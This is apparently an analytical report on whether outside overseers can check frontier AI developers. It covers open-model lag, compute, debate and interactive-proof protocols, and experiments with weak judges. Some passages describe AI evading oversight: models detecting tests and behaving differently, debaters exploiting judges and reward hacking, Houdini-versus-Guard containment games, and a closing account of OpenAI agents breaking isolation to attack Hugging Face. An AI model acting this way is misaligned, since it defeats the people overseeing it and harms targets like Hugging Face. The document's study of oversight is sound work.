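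Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. This estimate is imprecise because Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

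A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved in the meantime. When Kimi K2.6 was released, it was about 6 points behind the best closed model in Epoch AI's data. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, although the lag in months hardly changed. Epoch's average gap since January was also 8 points. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

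The newest figures, from December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a different index. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so an overseer who relies on open models usually works with a longer lag than the models' developers advertise. The best open model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which could matter to an American agency unwilling to run a Chinese model.

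Cyber security is relevant here because finding a flaw in software resembles part of an evaluator's job. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI on cyber tasks since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

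AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence, since it has few of them and cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. But investigating a trustee would also be a long task, so the higher figure may be more relevant to oversight.

AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Nor is it possible to predict from them whether open models will match the large jumps that AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three months after AISI's report, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag of the best open model at the time, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. That index differs from AISI's measure, so the estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July,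 but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI found in September that open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that such comparisons give models simple tools and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software. The gap in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

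The measured lag in 2026 therefore ranges from about two to seven months, much less than the exclusive-access argument requires. A small agency can download a model about as good as the best one on sale half a year ago, and nobody can withdraw it. But none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can find a false claim in a developer's safety report, so a model's general score is only indirect evidence of that ability.

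### What the lag leaves out

These comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A few reports indicate how capable private models are. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. A year later, another unreleased OpenAI system solved a million-dollar problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

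When an AI company's capabilities are hidden, outsiders can misjudge them. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Elon Musk said he had heard that one of the leading laboratories had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects bank accounts among other things, and Anthropic's share price rose by 15%. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rumours built for two weeks before Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. An internal version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two newer encryption standards. The attack did not involve RSA, and it would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

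During those two weeks, the only outsiders who could check the rumour were those Anthropic had shared its work with. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that these included the American government and a group of cryptographers. This was a short-lived monopoly on expertise. Nadim Kobeissi, one of the early readers, posted that the result had nothing to do with RSA, but the false story spread anyway. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said afterwards that there had been little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long.

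The episode also supports the hopeful view. Kobeissi, quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, called the result "deeply remarkable" and thought that Claude had found it entirely through prompting. Leading cryptographers from several universities reviewed the findings. None of these people had discovered the attack or could use the model that did, but they could judge what it meant from the papers. However, a claim that a model will behave well in untested circumstances does not come with a written argument that an expert can check line by line, as a mathematical result does.

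AI developers sometimes give selected users models, or versions with fewer safeguards, that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to strengthen their defences. In September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. These precautions are reasonable, because the skill needed to find a weakness in a bank's software can also be used to rob the bank. But they mean that an overseer with an ordinary subscription has a weaker tool than the trustee's staff, even on the day a model comes out.

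Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it turned to GLM, the Chinese open-weight model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of work by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes the incident. An organisation investigating the conduct of a trustee's AI could not use the strongest models on sale, and got the help it needed from a somewhat weaker model without those restrictions.

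Britain's AISI was able to test Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use, and reported the jumps it saw. Its American government counterpart, CAISI, also compares open and closed models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. In 2025, AI Frontiers described CAISI's testing of models before deployment as voluntary for the companies. By August 2026, the White House also had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

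There was at least one more instance in autumn, when the American government received Anthropic's cryptography findings, but receiving a result is different from being able to test the system that produced it. A regulator in a country without such an arrangement has to wait for a public release or use open weights. Outsiders can therefore examine restricted models only when a developer agrees, and mostly only in two countries with well-funded institutes. The exclusive-access argument is closer to the truth if it means this than if it means that no outsider can examine the models, which is wrong. A court or legislature that wanted to assess a restricted model would have to rely on the institutes' opinions.

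*Compute.* Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the hardware to run it. Running some open models is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Almost any regulator could afford a hundred attempts at those prices. But it would be renting the hardware, because the largest models need far more than an office can hold. @IT reports that Kimi K3 is in practice too big to run locally. An agency that must keep a trustee's confidential files on its own machines may have to use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within about a year, so such an agency could be up to a year behind.

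The trustee can also run many more copies. Brundage's hope that old AIs could "gang up" on new ones assumed ample computing power, which is very unevenly distributed. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including nearly all the world's regulators. Even in America, most of the hardware belongs to companies that an overseer might need to investigate, or to their suppliers. Demand for running models also appears to be growing much faster than capacity, according to estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If prices rise as a result, they will affect an agency on a fixed budget before a company with its own data centres.

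### From months of lag to length of task

Whether four months is a long time depends on how fast AI improves. One common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 estimate by the evaluation group METR that GPT-5 could handle software tasks of about two hours, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time, including one AISI published in May 2026, are close to four months.

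Let L be the overseer's lag and d the doubling time, both in months. If the overseer's model matches the frontier of L months ago, the frontier has doubled L/d times since then. The trustee's model can therefore complete tasks longer than the overseer's can by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Lag in months (L) | Doubling time in months (d) | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
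| 10 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, a trustee whose model can handle 16-hour tasks faces an overseer whose model can handle 8-hour ones. The ten-month lag in the third row is the upper end of AISI's range for 2025. An overseer four months behind released models would also be ten months behind the trustee today if the trustee had already been using its best system internally for six months. For an agency that is twelve months behind because it can use only small machines, the ratio would be 8.

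The last row shows the case that worries people who expect AI to speed up AI research. The lag is still four months, but progress is twice as fast, so the ratio has gone from 2 to 4. Newspapers could keep reporting accurately that open models were four months behind while the difference in capability kept growing. Forethought similarly warns that once progress accelerates, a delay of months could represent "an enormous capabilities gap".

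The formula is valid only if task length grows at a steady exponential rate throughout the lag. It compares one copy of each model, with the same amount of computing power, so it ignores the trustee's larger supply. It also assumes the lag is the same for long tasks as for short ones. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on long simulations. With a four-month doubling time, the ratio would be 2 for the short tasks and about 3.4 for the long simulations.

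Even a correct ratio of task lengths would not measure an overseer's ability to oversee, which can depend on what she has access to. Suppose a developer claims that the model it is about to release is the same file that passed its safety tests. If the overseer has the file and a digital fingerprint that someone recorded during the tests, she can compare the two in minutes with decades-old software. If she has neither, even a model a hundred times better than the trustee's would not help her.

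In other cases the ratio could be decisive. A flaw in the training process might take twelve hours of continuous work to trace. A model that can handle 16-hour tasks will usually find it, while one that can handle only 8-hour tasks will usually miss it. The overseer might be able to split the search into smaller pieces, but some flaws show up only when the whole system is examined at once. A ratio of 2 can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how many of the claims an overseer most needs to check are within reach of the trustee's model but not hers, which nobody has measured.

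### Will competition keep the gap short?

The usual reply is that no developer stays ahead for long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that brought Anthropic its revenue. RedMonk's analysts argue that a model only needs to be good enough for practical work. They take the closed models of November 2025 as one marker of that level, and think open models reached it between April and July 2026. The same reasoning favours overseers, who need a model good enough to catch a false claim, not one as good as the trustee's.

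A test by Epoch shows that open models can already help outsiders analyze a company's software. Its researchers gave GLM 5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Technical auditors also study other people's changes to a program to work out what had been wrong with it. But the model could study these changes because Firefox publishes its code, which AI developers don't do.

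Competition also helps because an overseer who distrusts one developer can turn to a rival. In November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that ranked between Anthropic's and the best Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A regulator examining Anthropic could therefore use an OpenAI model, or call as witnesses OpenAI's engineers, who would have the know-how and a motive to find fault. This is close to the councils that Weber described, in which a ruler let experts keep one another in check. Relying on rivals would work less well on questions where all the companies have the same interest, such as whether regulators should be able to inspect training data. A company might also be lenient with a rival if it expects to be examined next.

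The supply of open models is less secure than the lag figures suggest. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies, and in November the United States was tightening its rules on renting advanced chips to them. American developers were also making it harder to copy their models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, though several Chinese companies deny that they depend on it. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that these measures could increase the lag to nine months, which at a four-month doubling time would raise the ratio from 2 to about 4.8.

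Open developers may also stop being open. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. RedMonk finds that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights is getting longer overall, and that the reasons are shifting from safety to commerce. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open models, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Governments could also restrict access to open models. In July 2026, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models. If such a ban extended to public agencies, an American regulator would fall back on models like Ergo, which is twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

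A leading AI company might slow down voluntarily. The Straits Times reports that in early December, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training its next top model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety first. If other developers kept doubling the length of tasks their models could do every four months, that length would grow by about 30% in those six weeks. But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the delay and can't tell what Anthropic's existing internal models can do in the meantime.

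Competition may also make the secrecy worse. A developer that is two months ahead of three others has more reason to keep outsiders away from its best research system than one with no close rivals, because whatever it shows a regulator might reach a competitor. So although competition brings stronger models to market sooner, it could leave overseers knowing less about what each company has not released.

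## Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

An overseer whose AI is weaker than the trustee's can still catch a false claim if checking the claim is easier than producing it. For example, no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find the two prime factors of a typical 600-digit product in a practical amount of time. But an ordinary computer can multiply two proposed primes in a fraction of a second, and a wrong pair won't give the right product however much computing power the trustee has.

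Few claims about an AI system are this easy to check. An overseer usually has to question a party that knows the answers and may want to mislead her. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a weak questioner can learn in that position.

### How an interactive proof works

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and has two balls that look the same to her, and the prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides both balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. He can answer correctly every time if the balls differ in colour, but can only guess if they are identical. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the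 balls differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties that an interactive proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. In the example, that probability is one in a million, and a more intelligent prover could not raise it, because intelligence does not help with guessing a hidden coin toss.

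Complexity theorists have worked out how much a weak verifier can check in this way. They call a verifier weak if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. IP is the class of problems whose answers such a verifier can check by questioning one prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve when its memory, but not its time, is limited in the same way. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that the two classes are the same, a result written IP = PSPACE. One problem in this class is deciding who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the board, so the verifier cannot search them all, but it can still check a prover's claim about the winner.

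With two provers, a verifier can apparently check even more. MIP is the class of problems it can check by questioning several provers who cannot communicate with one another. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs, though these may be exponentially long. MIP = NEXP means that a verifier can check a claim even when the full proof is too long for it to read.

The provers have to be isolated for the same reason detectives question suspects in separate rooms. They may agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier is asking the other. If she asks one about several parts of the proof and the other about one of those parts, their answers are sure to match only if both answer from the same fixed proof, and she can then test that proof for errors. If they can exchange messages during the questioning, she is in effect questioning a single prover.

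The theorem doesn't require the provers to have different owners. A trustee could run both, but an overseer would then have only the trustee's word that they cannot communicate. To verify this, she would need to run them on separate machines that she controls, or have somebody she trusts do it. Otherwise she should treat them as one prover and rely only on the smaller guarantee of IP = PSPACE.

These theorems apply to problems with a complete mathematical definition, and there is no such definition of a fair contract or harmful advice. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) represents human judgement, or a database such as the web, as an **oracle**, which answers questions but whose workings nobody in the protocol can see. IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. AISI's alignment team has argued that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only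 if it still works for such computations.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), which is to have a second AI system argue against the first. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. The first system wrote the change, and the second, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human judge can now settle the debate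 by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

Each exchange narrows the dispute. If an argument has ten parts, each of those has ten parts, and so on for six levels, the argument rests on a million basic facts. The debaters can get from the main claim to one basic fact in six steps, and the judge has to check only that fact. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that with ideal debaters, a weak judge can decide every problem in PSPACE this way, even when the problem involves an oracle.

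The proof requires the honest debater to be as capable as the dishonest one, and Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described what is now called the **obfuscated arguments problem**, in which refuting a lie is harder than telling it. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the mistake, so the judge sees a detailed argument and a critic who cannot name an error in it. The problem has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

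A 2024 method called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debater making an argument to write it out in full, with enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. That protects the honest critic but loses much of the benefit of debate, because the debaters no longer go straight to one disputed detail.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, changes the critic's task. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and does not have to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that subclaim further. If the argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that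 any particular number is wrong. The prover now has to defend the details of its argument, and an obscure argument is no longer an advantage.

But an estimator who can doubt everything might also defeat an honest prover. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion's. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to all be true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion's chance falls to 37%. This argument is unstable, because few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.9% and the conclusion depends heavily on which is right. If the conclusion needed only any 60 of the 100 subclaims to be true, it would be almost certain either way.

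Honest estimators can win on average against a false argument, whether or not it is stable, with about as much computation as the prover uses. The method therefore errs towards rejection, and turns down a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. An overseer would usually prefer this to accepting false claims, though it would delay a trustee whose model is safe. The method also gives trustees a reason to offer several independent pieces of evidence rather than one long chain. The theory is still young, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had led to a mistake in the main theorem.

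### What 300 random checks can find

Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an overseer can sometimes do without the second debater. One prover is enough if the computation is **robust**, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The overseer can then spot-check the answers rather than confirm all of them.

If a fraction ε of the steps in a record are flawed and the verifier checks t of them at random, the chance that she misses every flaw is

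(1 − ε)^t

If 1% of the steps are flawed and a judge checks 300 of them at random, the chance that she misses every flaw is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she finds a flaw about 95% of the time. If one step in 10,000 is flawed, the same number of checks finds a flaw only 3% of the time.

| Share of steps that are flawed | Chance that 300 checks find a flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
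| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of checks a verifier needs depends on how many flawed steps it takes to produce a false conclusion, and hardly at all on the length of the record. Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion steps as on a hundred thousand. In a robust computation, a false conclusion requires many flawed steps, so a few hundred checks will probably find one. If a single wrong answer can change the result, there may be only one to find, and the verifier has to check nearly everything. This is roughly why no efficient interactive proof works for every computation that uses an oracle, as other researchers proved in 2025.

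The claims overseers care about differ in the same way. "The model refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests" is robust. If the true figure is 90%, a few hundred random transcripts will show it. "The model has never tried to copy itself to another computer" is not robust, because one incident in a hundred million sessions would make it false. To check a claim like that, an overseer needs a critic who knows where to look, or software that searches the complete logs.

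Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes by human judges, but it does not make a rare incident easier to find.

The formula also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. In their protocol, a person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If an inspector wrongly faults 1% of sound steps and makes 300 checks, a flawless record has only a 5% chance of passing. To pass flawless records 95% of the time, she could wrongly fault no more than about one sound step in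 5,800. In practice she would recheck a failed step before rejecting the record.

Smaller checks can help because people carry them out more reliably. In an example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a person has to check the product of two large tables of numbers. Five quick random tests meet the reliability target, while multiplying the tables out with the same total effort does not. But the researchers assumed how demanding each task would be and did not measure it with people.

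### Rewinding the prover

In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the verifier still does much more work than the judge of a debate. Guan and colleagues reduced that work in October 2026 by letting the overseer save the AI system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which she could not do with a human witness. The restored system has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The overseer can therefore question one prover much as she would question two who cannot communicate.

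One experiment tested this on a simple task. A weak image classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and voted on which digit it was. The computation collected votes on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority favoured a given digit. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier typically consulted the classifier only 74 to 80 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few checks were enough because the computation was so robust that a cheating prover would have had to change about 30% of the votes.

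The experiment measured the work the method requires more than its usefulness. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without the prover by sampling about as many votes. For the largest computations, the prover also took about 60 times as long as calculating the result directly.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier does not rewind. An overseer therefore has to control the machine the model runs on, or rely on hardware she trusts. She can control the machine if she runs an open-weight model on her own computers, but if she can reach a model only through the trustee's website, she cannot know whether anyone restored its earlier state.

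### Proving compliance while keeping trade secrets

A trustee may be willing to prove that it follows the rules but unwilling to show anyone its training data. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic tool that convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else, seems ideal for this. It works well when the check is an ordinary computation, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites existing systems that audit private models and training data this way. For example, a developer could prove that none of its training files matches a list of banned files.

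In October 2026, however, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that this is impossible in general when the check depends on an oracle, even if the verifier is allowed to work much longer than the computation takes. In one of their examples, a company wants to convince a partner that a new drug molecule passes a laboratory test. The partner could run the test, but would need a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure, a trade secret. An AI developer has the same problem if a rule bars its training data from containing anything an expert would consider dangerous. The overseer can confirm the expert's opinion of a document only by asking the expert, and she needs the document to do that.

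The proof compares two situations in which the overseer receives the same messages, but the secret data would pass the test in only one of them. She can tell the situations apart only by asking the expert about the data herself, so she has to learn what the data are. Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one could tell the judge. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge together are in the same position as a single verifier.

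There is an exception if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm which expert gave which answer to which question. Suppose an outside expert examines every document at the developer's offices and signs a judgement on each. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signed approval for every document, and the regulator learns that the documents complied but not what they contain. (The developer would also have to show that these were the documents it trained on.) This method needs only a standard cryptographic assumption, not an honest opponent or a robust computation.

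The regulator does have to trust the signer, who sees all the questions and must sign only genuine answers. If the trustee chose the signer, even a flawless proof would show only that someone the trustee picked had approved the data, and the expertise monopoly would remain. A laboratory appointed by the regulator, under a duty of confidentiality, would be much better. Trade secrets are therefore a weaker excuse than the impossibility result might suggest, because a trustee that cannot prove compliance while keeping its secrets from everyone may need to show them to only one outsider.

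### How weak judges do in experiments

Theorems about ideal debaters do not show how well real judges perform. Two studies from 2024 tested this and seemed to disagree. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges could not see. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

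Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters revealing evidence. An overseer who cannot read a trustee's logs is in the same position as Khan's judges. Debate could help her if at least one debater can read the logs and she can confirm what it quotes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens. They matched language models of different strengths in four games, in which a "Guard" played against a "Houdini". In the debate game, the Guard was the judge. In Mafia, a party game, the Guards had to identify a secret enemy among the players. In the other two games the Guard looked for hidden faults in code, or tried to contain an AI system at an imaginary company. Engels and colleagues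 rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings at that game. Evenly matched players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead on a general chatbot rating. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the imaginary company. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. More encouragingly, better judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, greater capability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards. The games are simple, and the models worked against oversight only because they were instructed to,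 so these percentages are not estimates of how well real oversight would work.

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one and the chain fails if any link fails. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that the game gives the Guard a 600-point advantage. Against a model that is 400 points more capable, a single Guard then succeeds 76% of the time and a chain of two equal steps succeeds 83% of the time. If the game favours neither side, the single Guard succeeds 9% of the time and the chain 6%. Brundage's hope that old AIs could check new ones is therefore most realistic for tasks on which the checker already has a large advantage.

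Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only from the model that produced the solution. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

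In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an agency could test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. It might also save money by stopping after one critique, which produced nearly all of the benefit, since further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

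In a larger study published in October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in three turns each of no more than 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before the debate and again after it. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

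Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A regulator who hears only from the developer is in much the same position as this second group.

But with two statements to choose from, 57.6% is not far above chance. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. So an agency should not assume that debate will improve whichever AI judge it uses. But the study does not show that people make better judges than AI, since even after the drop Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the people, who had started out knowing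 less.

A collaborative format may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With one pair of systems, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones. The format is riskier if one trustee built both systems, because they may agree on the same mistake.

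Developers can also use debate to train their models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that this makes models less likely to earn high marks from an AI judge without doing the task properly. They also cite a study in which debaters learned during training to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A trustee that trains its models through debate may well improve them, but an overseer would still need to test whether it had.

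### Which kinds of oversight are likely to weaken

All these methods need evidence to examine, such as a transcript, a log or a model's written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses how long such evidence is likely to remain useful. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They focused on the everyday work of auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents, which is a more modest aim than supervising superhuman systems.

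According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the report, existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Jordan Taylor, giving a personal view, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought people can usually catch an AI system that deliberately does something bad. But the techniques depend on features of current models that later ones may lack, and Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

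The most informative evidence today is a model's chain of thought, the text it reasons in before answering. Future models might reason in internal states that nobody can read, although experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Current models also store memories and communicate with one another in text, which could change too. Tests before release are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect them and behave differently.

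Monitoring only what a model does will reveal obviously harmful actions, but Taylor and colleagues do not think it is enough. They consider methods that examine a model's internal workings a promising backup. Developers already use some of the simpler methods, but the more advanced ones are not ready to replace what overseers may lose. Training models to be honest about their own behaviour is mostly at an early stage. These are expert judgements, not measurements. In the report, a "likely" problem is one with a 55% to 75% chance of becoming that severe before AI research is fully automated.

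Some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely measure many of the features that oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues want developers to track and report these features, to keep the most informative evidence out of training so that it remains an independent check, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident. An outside overseer can do little of this alone, because she cannot decide whether the next model will reason in readable text or recover a log that the developer never kept.

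## Whether overseers can rely on AI built by the trustee

A few days of work by AI agents can produce more pages of logs than a person could read in a lifetime, so an overseer who obtains a trustee's logs will probably need an AI system to search them. The strongest system she can get may be one that the trustee built. Three researchers were in this position in the summer of 2026, when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents.

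### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

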